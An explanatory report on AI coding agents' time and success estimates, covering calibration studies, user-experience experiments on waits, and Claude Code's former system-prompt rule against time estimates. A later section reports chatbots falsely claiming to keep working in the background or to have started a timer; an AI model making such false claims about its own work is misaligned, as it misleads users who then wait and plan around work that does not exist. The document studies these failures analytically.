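Estimates didn't reliably improve as a run progressed. On the box puzzles, Gemini's score for telling feasible runs from hopeless ones was 21.9 points higher over all its estimates than over its first ones, but on the software issues, Qwen's was 12.5 points lower. A harness should therefore check its agent's updated estimates against past results before showing them to users.

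### Stopping a run that will fail

The most useful update would be an early warning that a run is going to fail, but the models usually gave it late. When failing runs had used 60% of their budget, the models still rated success as possible in more than 70% of cases. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. By then, the token count alone would often have been enough warning.

Some warnings did come early enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

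| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs, all tasks | Tokens saved on failed runs, software issues | Failed software runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 20% | 12 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 51% | 12 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 45% | 8 of 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 7% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 29% | 7 of 18 |

The software issues are the most relevant to the programmer. In the 512 estimates sampled per model, no model called a successful software run impossible. An explicit "impossible" therefore looks more useful as a warning than a gradual loss of confidence, because the estimated odds of success in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. But the models missed at least 40% of the failures, so the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that a run is going well.

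Most of the false alarms came from the electronics supplier, where GPT-5.2 wrongly reported 176 times that success was impossible during 64 successful runs. Each run had 10 estimates, so the alarms came from at least 18 runs, and the harness would have stopped more than a quarter of the successful ones. The researchers also set the targets and limits after the runs so that half would fail, and some of those limits may have been obviously impossible to meet. For a real task, asking the user before stopping would be safer than stopping automatically.

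Training can improve the estimates, but mostly on the kind of task the model trained on. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on easier box puzzles, first by having it imitate correct answers and then by rewarding its own estimates. Its accuracy in telling feasible runs from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and the share of its ranges that contained the amount the run actually used rose from 10.5% to 47%.

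Coverage can exceed 47%. Versions trained to give much wider ranges reached 90% or more, but the midpoints of those ranges were typically off by about 170%. With the same kind of training, coverage reached 78.5% for the supplier's costs but 0% for the software issues. On a different task, trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their original score.

### Elapsed time or remaining time?

Showing people how much time remains can make waiting less pleasant, even when the time is accurate. In *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026), 425 people answered two sets of questions about pictures, with a wait of 10, 30 or 60 seconds in between. During the wait, they saw the seconds remaining, the seconds elapsed or no timer.

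People who saw the remaining time reported more frustration than those who saw the elapsed time (30.7 compared with 24.1 out of 100) and found the session slightly less pleasant (5.33 compared with 5.67 out of 7). People who saw no time felt that the wait was longer than those who saw a countdown did (4.06 compared with 3.70 on a 7-point scale), and some wondered whether the page had stopped working. None of the displays significantly changed how well people did on the second set of questions.

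The differences in frustration are small, and people rated the whole session rather than just the wait. Tan and Nov also excluded 165 of the 600 people they recruited for answering too few questions. If the wait made some of them give up, the results could understate the wait's effects.

Tan and Nov cite older experiments that were more favourable to countdowns. Countdowns often made a wait feel shorter than count-up timers did, and sometimes led to better ratings afterwards. Both results can be true, because a countdown can shorten the perceived wait while making people more impatient for it to end.

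Findings on progress bars are also mixed. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which fewer people gave up when the bar started fast and then slowed down. In other studies, people preferred bars that moved at a steady speed, which made waits feel shorter. A bar designed to start fast would also mislead the programmer if she used it to decide whether to wait.

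In Tan and Nov's experiment, the countdown was always right, but an agent's countdown would often reach zero while the agent was still working, or jump back up when the agent found another problem. Tan and Nov advise against precise countdowns for unpredictable waits and suggest describing the current status instead, with a cautious upper limit where possible. An agent could show "12 minutes so far, 90% likely within 32", which gives the exact elapsed time and makes clear that the finish time is uncertain.

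### Updates about the work itself

Telling users what an agent has done can make a wait feel shorter. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people and a simulated in-car assistant, on tasks that took 26 or 45 seconds. One version of the assistant announced its planned steps and interim results about every five seconds, for example that it had found a contact's address. The other stayed silent until it had an answer.

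Both versions finished at the same time, but people rated the one with updates as much faster (an effect of 1.01 standard deviations). They also trusted it somewhat more (0.38) and found the tasks slightly less demanding. In interviews, people wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, but they wanted detailed updates again for unfamiliar or important requests.

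The experiment had no version in which the assistant only said "still working", so it can't show whether people benefited from the content of the updates or just from signs of activity. The assistant also never failed, and updates that make people trust an assistant when it succeeds could also make them trust it when it is failing.

Users can also misread the wait itself. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed a chatbot's answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds for 240 people. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, although the same model wrote them all. Many thought the delay meant the chatbot was deliberating, though some people with long waits grew frustrated or doubted the system's reliability. A programmer could assume that an agent on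 a long run is working carefully when it is stuck, so the agent should explain in its updates why a run is taking longer than usual.

### Waits too short for other work

Many agent runs last only a minute or two. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily agent users about these waits. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its running notes hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven reported using their phones or social media. One said a run could end "within five seconds, or like an hour".

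The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It can read the agent's conversation, notes and code, but can't change the agent's work. While the agent runs, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the user's instructions left open, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore, and users can ask it questions or use it to draft their next instruction.

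Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it, building small web tools or generating videos. They waited 119 times in total, for a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling of divided attention (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
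| Feeling of making progress while waiting (1 to 7) | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Such updates are useful even if nobody can predict when the run will end. But people also found Sidecar more tiring, especially when it made suggestions too far ahead or too quickly. Several said the novelty had kept them engaged. The researchers didn't measure whether the finished tools and videos were better.

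Pu and colleagues planned to have a model predict the length of each wait, but dropped this because the predictions were inaccurate (usually too long) and varied with the model and platform. Sidecar instead uses the elapsed time, offering more suggestions as a wait goes on.

### When is a new estimate worth an interruption?

A display can update its estimate every minute without disturbing anyone, but a notification interrupts the user's other work. A notification is worth sending if it would change what she does and the benefit outweighs the interruption.

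The programmer's fallback takes 20 minutes to prepare and saves her two hours if the fix fails, so she prepares it only if the chance of failure is above 17%. She skips it at a 90% chance of success, but if the chance drops to 60%, preparing it saves her an average of 28 minutes. That justifies a notification even if she needs five minutes to get back into her other work. A drop from 90% to 85% doesn't change her decision, because the chance of failure is still below her threshold. A drop from 80% to 60% doesn't change it either, because she has already prepared the fallback.

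Mistaken notifications reduce the benefit. If half of the notifications are mistaken, and the chance of success in those cases is still 90%, the average chance of failure after a notification is 25%. Preparing the fallback then saves only 10 minutes on average. Similarly, the agent should notify her if the expected finishing time moves past the time she promised her customer, but not if it only moves from 3:12 to 3:14.

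An agent may also need to interrupt the user to have its work checked. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), checking intermediate steps saved a lot of time when the agent had made an early mistake, but took slightly longer than a single check at the end when the mistake came late. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. An early check therefore makes the most sense after a decision that much of the later work depends on, such as which database to change.

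The right moment also depends on what the user is doing. In *When2Talk* (2026), an experiment with an in-car agent, passengers rated messages most useful when they were using their phones on and off (5.00), and less useful when they were using them continuously (3.97) or watching the road (3.37). They also rated messages about high-priority events more useful than others (4.80 compared with 3.43). Tan and Nov also cite evidence that interruptions between tasks disrupt people less than interruptions during a task. A harness can hold a message until the user pauses, unless the decision can't wait.

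Even if an agent's estimates are honest, most of its updates about unfinished runs will be bad news. The 20 runs in the log lasted 18 minutes on average, so the agent starts with that estimate. Eleven of them ended by minute 10, after 7.4 minutes on average, and the other nine lasted 31 minutes on average. A user who gets an update at minute 10 therefore always learns of a delay, even though the average for all 20 runs is still 18 minutes. To find out whether the first estimates were too short, a developer must also count the runs that ended before any update.

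### Promising a check-in time

An agent can promise when it will next report rather than when it will finish, for example, "I'll send you the fix or an update by 3:35." This promise is easier to keep because the harness can almost always send a message on time, even if the agent hasn't finished the task. That is an advantage if people punish broken promises as harshly as they did in Gneezy and Epley's experiments.

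The check-in should come while the user can still act on it. Suppose the agent starts at 3:00, the programmer has promised her customer a fix by 4:00, and she would need 25 minutes to write it by hand. The latest useful check-in is then 3:35, which leaves her just enough time to write the fix herself. She would need an earlier one to allow for mistakes of her own. In the log, 18 of the 20 runs ended within 35 minutes, so she will usually have the result by 3:35.

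The harness should time the updates, because some agents are bad at keeping time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, Fable 5.1 ran over on 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. GPT-5.6 Sol was late on 91% of them. Even GPT-6 Astra, which kept time best, was more than 5% late on 167 of its 222 shortest requests, though usually not by much. These agents had to finish working on time rather than just send a message, but an agent that doesn't check the time will miss an update too. A timer in the harness can send the update even while the agent is waiting for a slow test.

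The agent should tell the programmer what has changed since the first estimate and what she can do about it. "Still working" is a poor update because she can already see that. A more useful one would be "The crash is fixed, but two payment tests still fail. Similar runs took another 20 minutes, and about 60% of them succeeded. If you need the fix by 4:00, I suggest starting on it yourself now."

A check-in time doesn't tell the user when to expect the result, so someone planning their afternoon also needs an estimated finishing time. The agent can give both by saying, "I'll probably finish by 3:10. If not, I'll update you at 3:35." None of the experiments described here compared a promised check-in with a promised finishing time, so it's unclear whether users would find the check-in reassuring or think the agent was avoiding the question.

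## When should an agent give no estimate at all?

An agent should give no estimate when nothing is running, or when its estimate is too unreliable to improve the user's decision. In other cases, giving no estimate makes it harder for the user to decide whether to wait, start another job or do the task herself.

For at least part of the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic told Claude Code not to estimate how long work would take.

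### Claude Code's rule against estimates

The rule was part of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The versions described here come from people who extracted them from the product.

*Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy from 9 December 2025, has a passage headed "Planning without timelines" that tells Claude to list concrete steps without time estimates and to "let users decide scheduling". It includes "this will take 2-3 weeks" as an example of what not to say. *Claude-Code System Prompt* (chigkim, 2026), a copy from 15 January, has the same passage and a new rule against time estimates when Claude presents options or plans. That copy lists a Qwen model as the one in use, so the rule came with the harness and also applied to another company's model.

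The rule then became wider. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy from early 2026, tells Claude to avoid estimating how long its own work or projects users are planning will take. The undated *03 – Doing Tasks* lists the rule among the instructions for all users, not among the extra ones for Anthropic's staff.

The rule was probably gone by April 2026. Piebald, which makes a tool for developers, extracts the prompts from each release and lists them in *Claude Code System Prompts*. The list for 17 April has no entry about time estimates, and the list for 22 June has none among the instructions for doing tasks. But the lists give only a title and a short description of each part, so the rule could have survived under another heading.

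Anthropic announced a much larger cut in July. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". If Piebald's lists are accurate, the rule against estimates had already been removed before that cut.

None of these texts explains why Anthropic added the rule or dropped it. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) suggests that some new safety rules in an earlier version were responses to real incidents, and this rule may have a similar origin. Anthropic cut other rules that had prevented the worst mistakes of older models but were wrong for some requests, and the same reasoning would apply to this one. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026) that a review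 of the prompt had found statements that were true in only 90% of cases.

Banning estimates stops the agent from guessing, but it also deprives a programmer of the estimate she needs when she has to promise her customer a delivery time. Testing whether the code works wouldn't reveal that problem.

### Minutes remaining on work that doesn't exist

A developer might want to ban an agent from giving time estimates because chatbots have given badly wrong ones. In *ChatGPT can't give me a timeframe properly*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking ChatGPT for a study course and being told it would take 30–45 seconds. Three hours later, ChatGPT still said it needed under a minute, and after two days it had produced very little. Another user replied that ChatGPT was guessing, because it couldn't tell the time or work in the background.

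Other users report the same problem. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew writes that GPT-4o often said it would return with finished code and never did. In *Let me get working on that for you*, a user describes waiting 20 minutes before confirming that nothing was running. TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long manual task like this* reports that a journalist had a similar experience with nine photos of printed tables. These reports show that people believed the chatbot and waited, though not how common the problem was.

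An ordinary chatbot works only while it is producing a reply, unless the product has started a separate process. A model can easily write "I'll have it ready in 20 minutes" because people often write that to each other, but in these cases no work was continuing after the reply.

The same sentence could be true in other products. OpenAI offers developers a background mode in which models such as GPT-5.2 work on long tasks while the developer's software checks their status. According to TechRadar, ChatGPT can also work in the background in its agent mode.

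Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* describes a related failure. When asked for a 10-minute timer, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have started one, but no alert had come after 30 minutes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said that a fix would take a year, though he was talking about keeping time rather than about false claims of background work.

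When a chatbot says it is working but isn't, it makes a false claim about the present, which the software around it (the harness) can check. This is different from forecasting 10 minutes and taking 30, because the future is hard to predict. A ban on time estimates wouldn't have helped Andrew, because a promise to come back misleads even without a number. It would be better to stop the model from saying that work is under way unless the harness confirms that a run exists.

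### Is the number unfounded, and is it a promise?

The argument for giving no estimate is that the agent's number has no basis, users treat it as a promise, and it influences their plans and the work even when it is wrong. If all three claims are true, giving the number only does harm.

When the chatbot wasn't working on anything, its time estimate had no basis. Recent coding agents' estimates have some basis. They are typically off by a factor of about three, but they get longer as tasks get longer, and a harness can correct a consistent bias.

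The claim is strongest for users' own projects. Whether a project takes two weeks or six depends on how many people work on it, what else they have to do and how long reviews take, and an agent rarely knows any of this. Its estimate may also assume that people will write the code. Suppose an agent tells the programmer that a quick patch would take two days and a cleaner design three weeks. She may choose the patch, although the agent could build either in an afternoon. The January rule against time estimates for options would prevent this mistake. Extending the rule to the agent's own runs is harder to justify, because the harness can time those runs and use the times to improve later estimates.

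Users do react badly to broken promises, but a developer can reduce this problem by having the agent word its estimate as a forecast.

### Does an estimate anchor people?

Better wording may not prevent anchoring. People's judgments tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even if they have no reason to trust it.

In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (2005), Aranda and Easterbrook asked people to estimate how long a software project would take from a description of what it had to do. Some descriptions included a manager's guess of 2 months and others a guess of 20 months, though the manager admitted to having no experience. On average, people who saw the 20-month guess gave estimates more than twice as long as those who saw the 2-month guess.

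In *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (2001), Jørgensen and Sjøberg found that an anchor number affected estimates even when they told the estimators it was irrelevant. So a warning such as "this is only a rough guess" may not protect a user from a bad estimate. The researchers also found that programmers with overly optimistic estimates spent less effort on their tasks and made more errors than those with realistic estimates.

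An agent that has promised to finish in 10 minutes might cut its testing short in the same way, though none of the studies described here tested this. A harness can avoid the risk by getting the forecast in a separate session, so that the working agent never sees it.

Being influenced by an estimate harms users only if the estimate is less accurate than what they would have guessed without it. Suppose a bug fix will take the agent 10 minutes, but the programmer assumes an hour because she would need that long. If the agent says 30 minutes and she settles halfway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale, she will expect √(60 × 30), or about 42 minutes. That is still too long, but closer than her own guess. If the agent says 120 minutes, she will expect about 85, which is further off than if the agent had given no estimate.

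Also, when an agent gives no estimate, other anchors can still influence the user's plans. In a 2004 paper, Jørgensen and Sjøberg found that customers' expectations could strongly affect developers' estimates, and that the developers didn't notice the effect or thought it was small. If the agent says nothing, the programmer may plan around the time her customer hopes for.

### What silence costs

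The prompt from early 2026 tells Claude to defer to the user on whether a task is too large to attempt. This rule is in tension with the ban on estimates, because the user can't make that decision well without some idea of how long the agent will need.

How much an estimate helps depends on how well it separates short tasks from long ones. Suppose half of the programmer's tasks take the agent 10 minutes and the other half take it 60. She could do any of them by hand in 25 minutes, and she can't do anything else while she waits. Without an estimate, delegating takes an average of 35 minutes per task, so she does everything by hand.

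Now suppose the agent labels each task "10 minutes" or "60 minutes" and is right with probability *q* for both kinds. She delegates the tasks labelled "10 minutes", which take an average of

10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 50*q* minutes,

and does the others by hand.

| Share of tasks labelled correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| No estimates | 25 minutes |
| 60% | 27.5 minutes |
| 70% | 25 minutes |
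| 80% | 22.5 minutes |
| 100% | 17.5 minutes |

In this example, the agent should give no estimate if it labels fewer than 70% of the tasks correctly. Above that, its labels save her time even though some are wrong. The threshold depends on the times involved. If she needed 40 minutes to do a task by hand, she would delegate everything without an estimate, and the labels would only help her pick out the tasks to do herself.

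A consistent bias can also make an estimate useless, even when the agent ranks every task correctly. If its forecasts are three times too long, it will say "30 minutes" for the short tasks and "180 minutes" for the long ones. The programmer will take these forecasts literally and do everything by hand, as she would have without an estimate. Correcting the bias would save her 7.5 minutes per task.

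The same test applies to the odds of success, which the rule in Claude Code didn't mention. A programmer who takes the odds literally is better off with no figure than with one as inflated as Gemini 3 Pro's 99% on bug fixes.

Giving no estimate can mislead a user, as can padding an estimate without saying so. If the harness's records show that a run will probably miss the programmer's 4:00 deadline, she needs to know that before she hands over the task.

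### Between silence and a guess

An agent that has no reliable estimate of its own can still give a useful answer to "How long will this fix take?"

| Answer | What it helps the user decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll reproduce the crash, fix it and run the payment tests." | Whether the agent has understood the task | Says nothing about time |
| "It'll be quick if I can reproduce the crash, but much slower if I can't." | Whether she can help, and what to watch for | Still gives her no time to plan around |
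| "Half of similar runs ended within 10 minutes, and 90% within 32." | Whether to wait, and what to promise her customer | Needs records of similar runs |

Claude Code used the approach in the first row while the ban was in force. In the same prompts, Anthropic told Claude to keep a to-do list and mark each item as soon as it was finished, which shows the user how far the work has got. But the number of items is a poor measure of the time left. In one of Anthropic's examples in the prompt, the list starts with two items, running a program's build and fixing any type errors. The build then turns up 10 errors, so Claude adds 10 more items to a list that had looked half finished.

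Telling the user what the time depends on helps most when they can supply the missing fact. The programmer may have the customer's file that triggers the crash, or know that the full set of tests takes 40 minutes. The agent could also give an estimate after trying to reproduce the crash. That estimate may not be much better than an early guess, because inspecting the task didn't consistently improve agents' forecasts on ProgramBench.

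A developer can forbid the model to invent estimates and still give the programmer a time to plan around by showing a figure from the product's records. If the screen shows "90% within 32 minutes" and the agent says "about an hour", the programmer won't know which to believe, so the developer could instruct the agent to refer her to the displayed figure whenever she asks about time. If the product has no records of similar tasks, the agent can say so, then list the steps and what could slow them down.
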